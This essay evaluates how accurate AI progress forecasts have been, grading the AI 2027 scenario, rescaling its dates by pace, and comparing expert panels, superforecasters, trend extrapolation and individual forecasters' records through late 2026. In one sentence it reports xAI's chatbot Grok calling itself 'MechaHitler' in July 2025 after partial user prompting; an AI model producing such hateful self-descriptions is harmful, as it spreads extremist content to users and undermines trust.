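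AI forecasters also have no track record on the most important question, when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived yet. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who forecasts well on short, precise questions, such as whether an AI will reach a given benchmark score this year, may do poorly on long, vague ones. They rate specific dates as low in robustness because the dates have no track record and depend heavily on the inputs. They give a high rating to trends in computing power and investment, and to the general shift towards earlier dates. That shift deserves more caution than they give it, because forecasters read each other's work and can all move their dates together for the same bad reason.

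They propose funding teams that are independent of the AI companies, in several kinds of institution, to challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes. The AI 2027 case suggests that independence from the modellers matters too, because the modellers left even a simple check, a backcast, to a critic.

### Scoring a conditional forecast

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began conditioning its forecasts on progress being as fast as technically feasible. Before then, its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The new condition makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score.

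Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028 if companies go as fast as they can, and it doesn't arrive. Whether this counts against the model depends on whether companies did go that fast. Many things could slow them a little, such as a safety review or a delayed permit for a data centre, and someone has to decide how much delay to excuse. Such excuses are available only for late milestones, so a generous judge will tend to favour forecasters who expect fast progress.

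The usual solution is to cancel any forecast whose condition fails, but this can create the opposite bias. For example, if a technology would be ready by the end of 2028 in 50 of 100 possible futures when nobody interferes, the correct conditional forecast is 50%. Suppose governments alarmed by fast progress delay the technology in 20 of those 50 futures, and in none of the slow ones. Cancelling these 20 leaves 80 futures. The technology arrives on time in only 30 of them, or 37.5%, so a forecaster who correctly said 50% would look overconfident.

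The forecasts may themselves help cause such interventions. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of fast progress can attract money and talent, which speeds up development, or provoke regulation that changes its course. If a government believes a forecast of an early date and acts on it, that action could make the forecast wrong.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating in advance what would count as a slowdown, for example a legal limit on training or a company pause longer than three months. A quantitative model also allows a better test than a bare date. The AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing power and staff as inputs, so after a few years someone could rerun the original version with the growth that actually occurred. If its path then matched the measured progress, the modellers had the equations right and misjudged only how fast companies would expand. This test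 works only if they save the code and inputs exactly as they were when they published the forecast.

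## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

The AI 2027 scenario can be checked before its main milestones are due because it gives dated figures for test scores, revenue, computing power and AI's help with research. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared 15 of these figures with what had happened since the scenario came out in April 2025, and concluded that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

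### What the authors graded

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from open-source projects, would rise from 72% at the time of publication to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a forecasting survey were also too optimistic about this test.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which prediction is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the AI 2027 website, but that curve contained an error.

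The story's financial forecasts were also only partly accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. But OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion in October 2025, while the story's leading company reached it in June.

Computing power was mostly on pace with the forecast, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. The authors' best guess was that no company had used substantially more computing power to train a model than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They were very unsure, because companies publish little about their training runs.

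The most disputed item is how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, and pointed out that the authors had scored it at just 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the score made the forecast look worse than it was. He and Lifland had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025, so their estimate for early 2026 was close to their old estimate for the starting point. Lifland's reply described progress as 17% slower than predicted, which is very different from progress at 17% of the predicted pace.

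A made-up example shows how the same numbers could produce both scores. Suppose the forecasters thought AI made research 1.13 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.25 by February 2026, but the true figures were 1.05 and 1.15. AI's contribution grew by 0.10 instead of 0.12, which is 83% of the predicted growth. Measured from the old starting figure of 1.13, it grew by only 0.02, which is 17% of the predicted growth. The higher score is the better guide to how fast AI's contribution is growing, and the lower one to how far reality is from the scenario's version of 2027. Neither score is a measurement, because the forecasters were comparing one of their own guesses with another.

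### From a pace to a date

A pace compares the time the story takes to reach some level with the time reality takes:

pace = months in the story ÷ months in reality

The valuation of $500 billion comes two or three months into the story and came about six months into reality, a pace of 33% to 50%. The authors' figure was 44%. To move a later event, a forecaster divides by the pace:

months until the event = months in the story ÷ pace

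In the story, AI fully automates coding after 21 months, around January 2027, and reaches superintelligence after 32 months, around December 2027. The table applies the formula to each pace the authors have published.

| Pace | Origin | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest average over categories | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | February, headline figure | December 2027 | May 2029 |
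| 75% | February, mean of the 15 items | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 84% | February, median of the 15 items | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 90% | August, top of the range | March 2027 | March 2028 |

The first four rows use the same data from the same month. The choice of average alone moves the date for coding by 11 months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 items concern computing power. A company that buys more chips than expected will probably meet several of those predictions at once, so they aren't independent tests. If the seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged only 53%. They also think the main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power achieves, not how much of it companies will have. That is a good reason to average over categories, even though doing so gave them a worse score.

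They did not take the rescaled dates as final. They expect companies to add computing power and staff more slowly, and when they accounted for this with the AI Futures Model, the period from automated coding to superintelligence moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

### A different set of items

A July note on the February post revised the estimate to about 75% of the predicted pace. In August AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Part of the rise came from new data. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and Lifland thought valuation growth had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to about matching it.

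But the group had also changed the set of items. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, did not grade the Chinese company's computing budget because it lacked data, and split the estimate of research speed-up into separate figures for public and internal AI systems.

Such changes could move the average by several points without any change in AI. If SWE-bench was scored at 19%, the share of its predicted gain that occurred, removing it from 15 items averaging 75% would raise the mean to 79%. The effect could be larger if the average were taken over categories. For example, if one of five categories contained only SWE-bench at 19% and time horizons at 104%, removing SWE-bench would raise that category from 62% to 104% and the overall average by more than eight points, which is most of the difference between 65% and 75%. Removing computing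 predictions that were on pace would lower the average, so the net effect could be small.

The group's decision to drop the old items makes sense for rescaling dates, because a score from mid-2025 is weak evidence of how fast AI is moving now. But missed predictions should stay on the list when judging how accurate the forecasts were.

The AI Futures Project's worst miss was public attention to AI. Its scenario had the public paying much more attention by mid-2026, but the survey the authors had chosen as their measure showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A reader of their post objected that this impression came from the sort of people who react to AI news, and the authors agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over their impression. They also relayed a suggestion to leave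 public attention out of the estimate of technical speed, because whether people notice AI doesn't affect how fast it improves. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace and brought the forecast dates forward.

### Grading by judgement

Much of AI 2027 is descriptive, so checking it against events takes judgment. It describes coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that agents had become more autonomous but saw no especially heavy use of such programs, and they counted the prediction as correct in spirit. AI 2027 also says that chatbots would no longer misbehave as badly as they had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but they could not decide whether this counted against the prediction, because users had partly prompted it.

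They did record misses. The story's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but they put the real lead at no more than two months. A reader objected that they hadn't named the leader and said that different companies now lead in different areas. In August they judged that the passage about early 2026 was very accurate but the one about mid-2026 was more of a miss. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the American companies' security was worse than in the story.

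Small choices affect even the numerical comparisons. In the story, China's best AI is about six months behind. One version of the August post put the real gap at seven months and another put it at four, but both called the prediction basically right.

Other people have reached broadly similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything forecast for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and put the delay at one month, "weeks, not months". If events that took four months in the scenario took five in reality, progress ran at 80% of the forecast pace. At that rate, an event forecast for January 2027 would happen in June.

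A separate website tracks 53 of the story's predictions. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. The other 22 were only beginning to show or could not yet be tested. If the first three groups count as successes, the success rate so far is 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of those with a clear verdict. These figures can't be compared with the authors' 65%, because the site counts predictions and the authors estimate speed. The site also uses the authors' own grades as a reference point, so its verdicts are not fully independent.

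The person who runs it noticed that most predictions about capabilities were behind schedule, while several about security were ahead. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI in the story could. A single figure for the pace of AI progress would hide this difference.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), published in October, ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. Todd took his figure for the overall pace of progress, 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, from AI 2027's own authors. His revenue comparison is a more useful check because it doesn't depend on their judgement. The scenario's leading company has annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

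### Inputs, test scores and real effects

The story's forecasts were most accurate for inputs. Computing power grew about as forecast, as one would hope over a year or so, since companies announce their data centres well in advance.

Its record on test scores is weaker and can change quickly. In February, time horizons were on pace with the typical model run, which reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In November, the best public AI systems had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. Their 80% horizons were shorter still, so they were more than two doublings short with a month left. Unreleased systems may be closer. The AI Futures Model does worse with its inputs adjusted to match the speed of the story, because it then predicts a horizon of about a year by the same date.

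Among real-world effects, revenue has grown much faster than in the story, while public attention and China's response have lagged. Kokotajlo gives revenue a lot of weight because customers pay for what AI can actually do. In the same exchange, Second Thoughts answered that revenue is extraordinary for such a young technology but low for AI as capable as the test scores suggest. Both can be right. AI has brought in more money than the story predicted for this stage, so the forecast passes the test its authors set, but that test can't show whether AI will soon replace a company's researchers.

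### Why the pace may not stay steady

Rescaling assumes that if progress has so far run at 75% of the scenario's speed, that ratio will hold for the rest of the scenario. But the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027, when AI takes over AI research. A reader of Second Thoughts complained that it is really two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then a massive jump, and that success in forecasting the ordinary part doesn't support the jump.

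The earlier example of a milestone five years away without AI's help shows how large the error could be. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to make research five times as fast by the time it reaches the milestone, which would then arrive after 28 months. If research is actually only twice as fast by then, the milestone arrives after 41 months. After a year, actual progress matches what the forecast predicted for just under 11 months, a pace of 90%. Rescaling the forecast to that pace gives an arrival after 31 months. A year of grading would make this forecast look nearly right, because the overestimated speedup has had little effect by then.

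The pace can also rise. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used METR's study of Anthropic to compare AI's effect on research with the story again. They estimated that reality was five months ahead, having taken 19 months to reach a point that comes 24 months into the story, a pace of 126%. In February, they had put the pace at 17%, based on their estimate of AI's effect on software research. The two comparisons use different measures, but a quantity that can go from far behind the story to ahead of it within nine months is poorly suited to rescaling by a constant pace.

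The five-month lead is uncertain. Lifland and his coauthors started from METR's central estimates, which are that the pace doubled and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that makes AI's contribution 2^0.8, or about 1.7x. If the overall speed-up were only 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2x, and the lead would shrink or disappear. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of that acceleration.

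The authors gave rescaling little weight when they set their forecast dates in August. Rescaling pointed to mid-2027 for the Automated Coder, but Kokotajlo moved his median only one month earlier because of it.

### The authors' changing medians

The grades measure how accurate the story has been. The authors themselves expected slower progress than the story describes, and their expectations have changed a good deal. The table gives their all-things-considered medians.

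| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | 2028 (for the intelligence explosion) | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Assuming steady progress, Lifland's median of 2030 implied little more than a third of the story's pace. By that measure, AI has progressed much faster than he expected, and the story has so far been a better guide than his median. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since he could have expected normal progress at first and obstacles later.

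After April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved almost two years later and then about two years earlier. By August 2026, it was almost the same date as in April 2025, though for a similar, slightly easier milestone.

Such reversals don't by themselves show that the forecasting is flawed. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't know which way the next revision will go, because any evidence that predicts its direction should already be included in the forecast. Repeated revisions in the same direction would be more suspicious than reversals.

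The size of the revisions can also be tested. If p is the probability that a forecaster first gives to an event, and every later change is a correct response to evidence, then the squares of all the changes up to the day the question is settled will add up, on average, to

p × (1 − p)

A forecaster who starts at 50% therefore has a budget of 0.25. Moving to 30%, back to 50% and then to 70% uses 0.12 of it, so swings that look erratic can be reasonable. A forecaster who regularly goes over the budget is reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project publishes the full spread of its forecasts at each update, so outsiders could run this test on a fixed question, such as the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028.

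By a looser standard, the swings are small compared with the stated uncertainty. Lifland's 80% range in April 2025 ran from 2026 to after 2050, so a two-year shift in the median is consistent with it. But with a range that wide, readers could learn rather little from the median, and a model can be uninformative even when its forecasts are updated sensibly.

The cause of each revision matters more than its size. The move to later dates in 2025 came mostly from replacing the model, so it reflected errors in the earlier model and only partly the progress of AI. The reasons AI Futures Project gave for its April 2026 revision were mostly about AI progress. New systems had kept up the fast trend in time horizons since 2024, METR's revised tasks gave a steeper trend than the old ones, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Anthropic's coding tool,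 Claude Code, had also reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

One change in April is harder to classify. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 had already affected the forecast through its measured time horizon. A system can be more useful than its time horizon suggests, so the second adjustment may be legitimate, but adjusting this way can easily count the same evidence twice.

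New data should also make forecasters more certain on average, "or else we're messing something up", as AI Futures Project told a reader. Uncertainty could still grow in a particular year, for example if progress was slower than expected and the likely dates spread over a longer period.

Two people who see the same informative evidence should also move closer together, but Kokotajlo and Lifland did not. Their medians were about two years apart in April 2025 and 26 months apart in August 2026, although by then the milestone was much nearer. Measured from August, Lifland expected to wait 41 months and Kokotajlo 15. After a reader pointed out a similar pattern in their forecasts for more advanced AI, Lifland replied that the ratio of waiting times exaggerates the difference, but he agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning. After a year and a half of measurements, they still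 disagreed, chiefly about how capable an AI must be before it can replace engineers.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts converged in November. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's report, and Kokotajlo's moved from the end of 2028 to 2027. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. This is a very large revision for three months. Their model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied. That output determines how fast everything else in the model happens, so this surprise matters more than the occasional one of that size that any model with many outputs will produce.

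Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision went in the right direction but came months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. If he is right, part of the November jump was predictable in October, and a well-run forecast should avoid predictable revisions. He also thinks some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

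Tadepalli disagrees with the revision itself. He points out that METR's study of how far AI has automated AI research at one company is no evidence about the next step, from an automated researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. Sceptics have long argued that collecting data outside AI research will slow that step. He also notes that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals' public systems this year, even though its data on research automation resemble OpenAI's more than METR's account of Anthropic. That would be surprising if a company's progress depended mainly on how much its own AI speeds up its research.

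### Forecasts from before AI 2027

Older forecasts have had longer to go wrong. Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 is the best example of a model with a sound structure and a bad date. As Astral Codex Ten explains, she combined five guesses about how much computation the training would take, and the date then followed from a simple division:

years to wait = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

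If AI needs 12 more orders of magnitude (factors of ten), it will take 24 years at half an order of magnitude a year, or 12 years at one a year. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing power and more efficient software, as Cotra assumed, but a modest error in the growth rate was enough to make the forecast date wrong by decades. She moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040, two years after publishing the report.

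The feedback loop in Davidson's 2023 model moved its median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. Updating the inputs brings the model's date forward by roughly another ten years, so correcting the growth rates mattered about as much as adding the feedback loop, which was the new and controversial part of the model.

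Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected computing power and software efficiency each to add about half an order of magnitude a year, and wrote that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was strikingly plausible by 2027. According to scorecards from two years later, the growth rates were roughly right, though individual AI systems were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, or six months of progress at his combined rate of one order of magnitude a year. Investment in AI exceeded his projections.

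His clearest mistake was about competition. He expected freely downloadable AI to fall behind as American companies kept their methods secret, but Chinese developers stayed within months of the leading systems. This matters more to his argument than a missed date would, because he based much of his policy advice on the idea that secrecy would give the United States a lasting lead. AI 2027 similarly misjudged how far the leading American company would be ahead of its domestic rivals. Comparing the actual pace of progress with the forecast pace would not reveal either error, because both concern the developers' positions relative to each other.

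The 2024 and 2025 forecasts correctly predicted the growth of computing power over one or two years, while Cotra had to project it over decades, so their accuracy on inputs is not evidence that forecasters have become better at long-range projection. Their most important claims cannot be checked yet, because Aschenbrenner's date for an AI researcher and the story's date for automated coding both fall in 2027.

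## Do forecasters who rely on judgement do better?

Using their own judgement, AI experts and forecasters with good records badly underestimated AI test scores in the early 2020s. They predicted the 2025 scores much better, but expected about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

### The early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems from his own group. The best AI then scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported an actual score of 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the forecasters expected 57% and AI scored about 68%.

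The forecasters were unlucky that the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 without any such limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50.3% by then.

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts the following year and did well. The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his probability distribution for MATH and the 66th percentile of his distribution for MMLU. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judged that the crowd on Metaculus had done about as well as he had. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and still missed the MMLU score by a wide margin.

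The largest early test was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October. Some were experts in the subject, and the others were superforecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament backed by US intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened with AI.

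| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts may have done better partly because they had better information. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH in 2024. Steinhardt traces this low estimate to Minerva, a system that raised the record from 7% to 50% that summer. The experts may have heard about Minerva before making their forecasts.

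The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. Both expected far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a simple extension of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend. These results are a reason not to assume that judgement improves forecasts, but they are weak evidence about AI because most of the 38 questions concerned other subjects. Many were also about rare events or quantities that change slowly, where extending a trend is hard to beat.

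### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. It received 421 responses between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
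| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

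The test-score forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022, but the comparison favours the later group. They had to look only one year ahead, and most worked or studied in AI. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was more inclined than most to predict fast progress.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by accident. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was roughly 30 points too low and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high, so the median of all the forecasts was almost exactly right.

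Respondents could also give 80% ranges, and about a third did. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was also uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. A good record of predicting test scores a year ahead is therefore little help in choosing between forecasters who disagree about when AI will replace researchers.

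Three people from the AI Futures Project who entered under their own names came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, according to the organisation's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Kokotajlo came 41st, but he had answered before o3, and he came eighth among the 138 people who did so. These are good results, though staff who did badly could have stayed anonymous.

### A trend, a scenario and a crowd

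The revenue question allows a fair comparison between judgement and a trend line, because AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) records the figures that respondents saw. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. December 2025 was two more eight-month periods away, so the trend gives, in billions of dollars,

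3.6 × 2.25² = 18.2

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in 15 months, to an expected $1 billion at the end of 2024. Another year at that rate would bring it to $6.3 billion. With xAI's $0.1 billion, the total is about $25 billion.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, trend in the survey's figures | End of 2024 | $25 billion | $30.4 billion |
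| Three companies, survey median | Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI alone, trend in the survey's figures | End of 2024 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI alone, AI 2027 scenario | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

Extrapolating the revenue trend gave a much more accurate forecast than the crowd's, using the same information. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which was slower than it had been growing. The detailed scenario was only as accurate as the trend, even though it could draw on a few more months of news. One question isn't enough to rank the methods, and it is easy to pick a trend that fits once the result is known. But starting OpenAI's trend in October 2023 instead gives nearly the same answer.

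Metaculus ran the same questions, and its forecast in February 2025 was $19.7 billion for the three companies. Only three people contributed to that forecast, too few to judge the platform's accuracy.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts and the first results. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a panel median does not show the wide spread of opinion.

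The panel's early forecasts have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier systems had already solved three between them, so the miss is less dramatic than it sounds.

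In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered a harder question about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved by then. The median expert gave a 60% chance, a quarter gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

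The median expert gave the event a 60% chance by 2040. Its early arrival doesn't make that forecast wrong, but the date was very surprising given the forecast. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years implies only about a 7% chance in the first 14 months. Experts who expected AI to improve steadily would have given those months even less.

In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had even closed. (Naam puts the figure nearer four hours.)

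Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original trend. METR had published faster estimates in January, however. The table extends the starting value to the end of 2026 at each of those rates.

| Source of forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
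| METR's trend since 2019 (196 days per doubling) | 3.7 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023 (131 days) | 5.8 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 (89 days) | 11 hours |
| AI 2027 model, typical run that matches the scenario's speed | 120 hours |

The last row can't be fairly compared with the others, because it dates from April 2025 and comes from the faster runs of the model. In November, public systems had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. If the ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons is similar to that of earlier systems, their 80% horizon is between two and a half and seven hours. The panel's forecast could still turn out close, but the trend since 2023 looks at least as accurate.

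### Individual records

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. She too predicted only about $17 billion in revenue, and she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon was then just under five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth looked faster, she set her median higher, at 24 hours.

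A few weeks later, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She guessed that the figure would be above 100 hours at the end of the year. Her other reasons included AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler.

METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November is much closer to her first forecast than to her revised one. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks and companies have stronger systems that they have not released. Still, the modest adjustment she made to the trend in January was more accurate than the trend alone. Her much larger revision, prompted partly by one very noisy measurement, has so far made the forecast worse.

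Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks, giving five easier ones an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five harder ones a 20% chance. In August, with help from two AI models, she scored them in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done: finished a Pokémon game | Not done: match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 |
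| Organising | Unclear: a child's birthday party | Not done: a wedding with 100 guests |
| Video | Close: a coherent four-minute film | Not done: a film of festival quality |
| Making games | Probably done: a simple visual novel | Not done: a very good long game |
| Mathematics | Done: the hardest Olympiad problem | Arguable: a publishable paper from scratch |

The score in the arguable case depended heavily on the scorer. AI systems had proved more than a dozen new results, but several people doubted that the systems could explain these results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, so she counted the prediction as met in spirit.

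She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her probabilities imply that AI would reach about five milestones by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. By mid-August, AI had clearly reached two, probably reached a third and arguably reached a fourth. That count alone doesn't show that progress was faster, and her conclusion rests mostly on how decisively AI had passed the mathematics tasks.

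The annual State of AI Report has a longer record. By its own count, its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of the misses had the direction right but expected the change too soon, according to the State of AI Report (2026). In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. Its predictions were good on what AI companies would do and bad on investment and geopolitics.

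They grade their own predictions, though they publish a reason for each verdict. A bigger obstacle to judging their accuracy is that they don't attach probabilities to the predictions. A hit rate of 48% would be excellent for events that seemed 20% likely and poor for events that seemed 80% likely.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on test scores, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion. The survey closed in January, but its questions run until the end of December, so final scores aren't available yet. One question asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizon. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the median at about 3.9 months. METR's November estimate was 3.6 months, so the traders' forecast looks good so far.

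AI systems can now make judgement-based forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they have probably matched superforecasters on that test, which mixes questions from prediction markets with questions about economic and other data series. These are mostly familiar kinds of question with plenty of past data, so the result doesn't show that AI can predict its own progress any better than superforecasters did.

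### How the wording changes the answer

Forecasts of distant milestones can't be checked yet, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues treat the second milestone as including the time businesses need to adopt the technology. But 69 years seems a very long time to adopt machines that are already better at everything, so many respondents probably gave inconsistent answers. Even when the definition stays the same, presenting the choice differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

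In the June 2026 results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The question defined AGI as an AI on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. An AI that could replace every software engineer would not qualify if it did badly in one other desk job. A median of 2050 for AGI is therefore compatible with an Automated Coder arriving around 2030.

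The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An unconditional probability of 50% therefore corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. That date, rather than 2050, is comparable with a model's unconditional median.

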